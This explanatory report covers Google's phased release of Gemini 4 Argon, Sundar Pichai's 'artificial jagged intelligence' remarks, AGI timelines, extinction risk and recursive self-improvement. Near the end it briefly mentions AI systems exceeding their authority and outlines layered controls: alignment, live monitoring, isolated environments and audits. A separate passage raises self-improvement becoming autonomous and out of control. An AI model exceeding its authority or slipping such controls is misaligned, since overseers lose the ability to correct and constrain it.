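Pichai's signature therefore doesn't show whether he supports pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia also signed, though both had criticised the idea of a coordinated slowdown earlier that month. Amodei, who wanted one, signed too and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

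### The restricted release of Argon

The next day, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, but at first let only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts use it. According to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, Google wanted to avoid misuse by hackers. Argon was very good at finding and fixing serious software flaws, and hackers could exploit the flaws it found. Google also gave the US government early access and said it would gather feedback from testers before a wider release.

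The experts got access through Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program, which gives organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so that they can repair their systems before attackers have tools of similar strength. This is a sensible way to handle a capability useful for both defence and attack, and it is the clearest case in 2026 of Google limiting a product because of its risks. The restriction also hurt Google, which was behind its rivals and needed a strong flagship.

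But the restriction was short, and Google had never presented it as more than a first stage. On the day of the announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described the model as "rolling out soon". Thirteen days later, on 13 October, a second post by Kavukcuoglu with the same main title announced that Argon was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) described the release more accurately than AFP's word "withhold" did.

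Whether 13 days was long enough depends on what the experts achieved in that time. They may have found many flaws, since Argon is meant to find them quickly. Repairing them is slower, because a hospital or telephone company has to test each fix and install it without interrupting its service. Google also had safeguards that didn't depend on the delay. It designed Argon to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the wide release, describes Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

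Kanchwala reported that Google planned to widen access first to paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers. That order can be defended on safety grounds, since Google knows more about paying customers than about anonymous users and can close their accounts. It would also suit a company that simply wanted to earn money from an expensive new model.

Commercial pressure was strong by then. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the wide release came "after months of delays" and was an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting the summer's delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google had kept customers waiting months for a model that was good enough, then another 13 days for what it said were safety reasons. Some safety work must have gone on during the earlier wait too.

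Google also had reasons for caution unrelated to its slogan. In June the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, AFP reported, and had since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. Anthropic was also limiting Claude Mythos Preview to a few trusted organisations. A company that released a model with Argon's hacking abilities to everyone at once, without first showing it to the government, would have risked having to withdraw it.

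## What has Pichai said about AGI, and what is "artificial jagged intelligence"?

Pichai's best-known remarks about AGI come from a June 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist and podcast host, not from X. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai brought up "artificial jagged intelligence" (AJI), estimated when AGI would arrive and discussed whether AI could destroy humanity. The episode's page links to @sundarpichai, but no post has turned up in which he links to the episode or repeats the remarks.

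### Where the phrase comes from

Fridman loosely defined AGI as human expert level in many of the main fields of human activity, and asked whether it was possible by 2030. Before answering, Pichai suggested adding "artificial jagged intelligence" (AJI) to the vocabulary. He described being impressed by a model and then finding, "trivially", that it makes numerical errors or can't count the r's in "strawberry", but he didn't formally define the term.

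Pichai was impressed by a Waymo, one of Alphabet's self-driving taxis, driving through a crowded San Francisco street, and by Astra, a Google assistant that answers questions about what a camera shows. In a clip that Fridman inserted, someone asks why there is a skinny building in the neighbourhood, and Astra replies that it's a street light. Pichai saw "glimpses" of AGI in such moments, but the simple errors showed him that it was still far off.

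Pichai didn't know who had used the term first, but thought "maybe Karpathy did". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had posted about "jagged intelligence" on X on 25 July 2024. He used the phrase for the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can solve complex maths problems but fail at "very dumb" ones. In his examples, one model gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, others made nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe, and ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three.

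Pichai was therefore right to tentatively credit Karpathy, at least for "jagged intelligence", and his examples closely resemble Karpathy's. The idea is a little older. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, notes that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, replied to Karpathy with a 2023 paper that Mollick had co-written. It describes a "jagged technological frontier", where some tasks are easy for AI while others that seem no harder are beyond it. The post concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy. That's possible, but Karpathy wrote that he came up with the term himself, and Mollick's reply shows only that a similar phrase already existed.

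Karpathy used the phrase to describe a puzzling fact about models, whereas Pichai said that "we are in the AJI phase", which presents jaggedness as a stage on the way to AGI. The abbreviation encourages that reading because it differs from AGI by only one letter.

### What an average score hides

An invented example shows why jaggedness matters to someone choosing a model. Two models take the same five tests:

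| Test | Even model | Jagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 70% | 100% |
| Writing code | 70% | 100% |
| Translation | 70% | 95% |
| Reading a chart | 70% | 45% |
| Counting letters | 70% | 10% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |

The models tie on a leaderboard that publishes only the average. But suppose a job requires getting mathematics, code and translation all right. If mistakes on one task are independent of mistakes on the others, the even model succeeds about 34% of the time and the jagged one about 95%. For a job that needs all five skills, the even model succeeds about 17% of the time and the jagged one about 4%, so customers with different jobs could have opposite experiences of the jagged model.

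The even model's weaknesses are also easier to anticipate. Someone who has seen the jagged model solve a competition problem will naturally assume it can count letters, because a person who could solve that problem certainly could.

### Is AJI an explanation or an excuse?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards this loss of predictability as the central problem. She wrote in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that one human skill can often predict ability at similar ones, but AI tools fail surprisingly on problems close to those they do well. By this standard, AJI is a useful warning that a model's success on a hard task is weak evidence about an easier one. That warning is more specific than Pichai's advice to the BBC not to "blindly trust" AI tools.

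Calling it a phase is more questionable. Mitchell cites Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in autumn 2025 that the problem had no easy fix because models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. If Sutskever is right, developers may keep correcting individual failures, such as "strawberry", without making the next one easier to predict.

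Under Karpathy's later explanation, developers have more control over the problem and more responsibility for it. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he attributed most of that year's progress to long training runs with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This method works best where answers are easy to check. According to a set of online notes on Karpathy's account of jagged intelligence, models therefore peak in mathematics and code and stagnate where answers are hard to check.

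The notes also cite the choice of training data as a cause. Karpathy said GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data, although the improvement looked like a benefit of building a bigger model. Some of a model's strengths and weaknesses therefore reflect what the company decided to work on. Google's attempt to improve Gemini 3.5 Pro's coding by changing its training data fits this account.

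Pichai used the term while answering a question about AGI, not while defending a faulty product. He brought up the errors himself, when a chief executive might have preferred to talk only about Waymo. But he also said that letter counting tripped up "most models", which presents the errors as a phase the whole industry is going through and makes no particular company responsible. AJI is fair as a general description. It would be a poor answer to a customer whose accounts contained a wrong total, unless Google had told that customer beforehand where the model was unreliable.

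### AGI "slightly after" 2030

Pichai eventually told Fridman he thought AI would "just fall short" of AGI by 2030 and reach it slightly later. He recalled that the founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had talked in 2010 about a 20-year timeframe. He said people at Google had also talked of a couple of decades after its researchers taught a neural network to recognise cats in 2012. His estimate, for which he offered no calculation, is close to what he and his colleagues expected in 2012, since 20 years from then is 2032.

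He cared more about the point that the exact date and definition of AGI don't matter much. By 2030, he said, progress would be so dramatic that society would be dealing with its good and bad consequences "in a big way", whatever people called the technology. He gave the example of AI-generated video, saying society needs an agreed system for disclosing it because people will otherwise struggle to tell what is real.

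He is right about that example, because a fake video can deceive voters whether or not the system that made it counts as AGI, and a government that waited for agreement on the term would act too late. But no one can check a forecast without a definition. Pichai said that people "constantly move the line" for AGI, so in 2032 he could plausibly say that it had arrived or that it hadn't. Some thresholds also affect what happens next. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, for instance, progress may speed up.

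Hassabis was more willing than Pichai to treat AGI as an event to prepare for. In May 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind, he said that it could arrive in four years or sooner, by about 2030. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical approach, and that he described humanity as standing in the "foothills of the singularity". (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict.) His date was only slightly earlier than Pichai's, but he warned that society had only a few years to prepare.

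### Extinction risk

Fridman also asked Pichai for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilisation, and put his own at about 10%. Pichai didn't give a number. He said one always has to think actively about the technology's risks, then explained why he was optimistic.

Pichai drew on running a company to argue that an organisation can achieve almost anything if all its members work towards one goal, but that it is very hard to organise all of humanity that way. He thought a high risk of extinction would change this, because everyone would have the same interest in preventing it and people would make more progress against it. He therefore saw a "self-modulating aspect" to the danger, with people working harder to reduce it as it gets worse.

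The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript is inconsistent about how high Pichai thought the risk already was. In the main conversation, he says "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that he has faith in humanity to meet the moment. The opening highlights contain what seems to be the same passage, but with "that doesn't mean" before "I think", which nearly reverses the meaning. The transcript carries a warning that it may have errors. The first version is more likely to be correct, because "but I have a lot of faith in humanity" follows naturally from an admission that the risk is high. The recording, at about 46 minutes, is a safer source for quoting the line.

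Pichai's argument is reasonable for a danger that grows slowly and visibly, but much weaker for one that arrives suddenly or that experts disagree about until it is too late. People who share a fear must also agree on a response. If everybody trusts humanity to react in time, fewer people will feel a need to act early. The September 2026 pacing proposal is some evidence for Pichai's view, since rival executives responded publicly to the risk, but they had agreed on few details.

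### The October 2026 interview

Pichai discussed these subjects again in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast*, published on 20 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) covers the business side. Long Yue's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* ("Google CEO's latest interview") gives the fuller account, in Chinese. Because Long translated Pichai's answers, Pichai's English wording may have been somewhat different.

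Pichai said that having enough computing power to stay at the frontier was non-negotiable and that Google planned everything else around it. Google DeepMind gets first claim on the company's chips, even though Google Cloud could rent them to customers. Pichai described this as "forgoing short-term revenues", though EconoTimes noted that he didn't estimate how much revenue Google gave up or how much capacity went to research.

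Part of his reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. As Long explains the argument, when a company uses its models to build the next generation, a mediocre model leads to a weaker successor. A company at the frontier also sees new abilities earlier and can prepare for them. If this is right, falling behind puts a company at a greater disadvantage with each generation, and it makes sense to give up some cloud revenue to avoid that.

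In 2025 Pichai told Fridman that AI was "recursively self-improving", or at least capable of it, and that this set it apart from electricity and the internet. He hoped there would always be humans in the loop. According to Long, Pichai said sixteen months later that agents worked alongside human researchers at every stage of building a model, with some of the process automated, and that Google was still quite far from the end state of self-improvement. Long calls that end state autonomous and out of control, but Pichai doesn't define it that way in the quoted answer.

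"Far" here refers to distance along a spectrum of autonomy. Pichai gave no date, so his remark is compatible with rapid progress. On 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that it had also helped the laboratory launch models faster. He and Pichai can both be right if people still direct the work while AI does more of it. But release dates are a poor measure of the effect, because a company can launch several related models quickly after finishing the hardest one.

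The best numbers concern programming. Pichai told Fridman in 2025 that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster, and that this mattered more than the share of code written with AI suggestions, then about 30%. In October 2026, by Long's account, he said that within four weeks of getting Argon, Google's developers had produced 30% more code and had to undo about a third fewer changes. Long's word for the first figure literally means code "sales", presumably a mistranslation of code "shipped". The four weeks must include internal use before the launch, since Google had announced Argon only 20 days before the interview came out. The fall in undone changes suggests that quality also improved. But by Pichai's 2025 standard, the amount of code matters less than engineers' speed, and neither 2026 figure measures how much sooner the next Gemini model will be ready.

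A shortage of chips could also slow the process down, because agents that propose more experiments need more computing power to run them. Pichai said that decisions made in 2024 determined the computing power Google had in 2026, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. But he thought some scarcity was good for researchers because it pushed them to find more efficient algorithms, and AI agents could help with that too.

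Kantrowitz also raised recent cases of AI systems exceeding their authority. Pichai's answer was to rely on several layers of protection, including alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), live monitoring, isolated environments for running models, and controls that business customers can set. As he had at the White House three weeks earlier, he compared the next step to financial accounting, with common standards and independent auditors. These layers help only if no single failure can get through all of them, which an outside evaluator could usefully test.

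### How the timeline looks in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress than Pichai did in 2025. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than Fridman's "human expert level" in many fields, so the probability they give to AGI in his sense by then should be at least as high.

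The forecasters relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. They therefore disagree with Pichai largely about how far self-improvement can go while people are still involved. His estimate is also 17 months older than theirs. He may have changed his mind since then, but neither account of the October interview gives a new date for AGI.

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than Pichai's remarks about numerical errors might suggest. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major conjecture about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional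 Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

These results don't refute jaggedness. Karpathy's 2024 post already listed complex mathematics among the things models did well, and by his later explanation, models should be especially strong in fields where a computer can check the answer. They are now far better at mathematics, but refuting jaggedness would also require showing that their weaknesses had disappeared, by testing strong models on many easy tasks, including ones where success is hard to check.

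Within mathematics, though, AI's abilities may be less uneven than sceptics expected. Djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The results also show why gaps in a model's abilities shouldn't be reassuring. A model that miscounts letters can still settle a famous conjecture or find a serious flaw in a hospital's software, and those abilities have consequences whether or not anyone calls the model AGI. Pichai's broader prediction that progress would be dramatic before 2030, however AGI is defined, has therefore held up better than his date for AGI, which now looks cautious.
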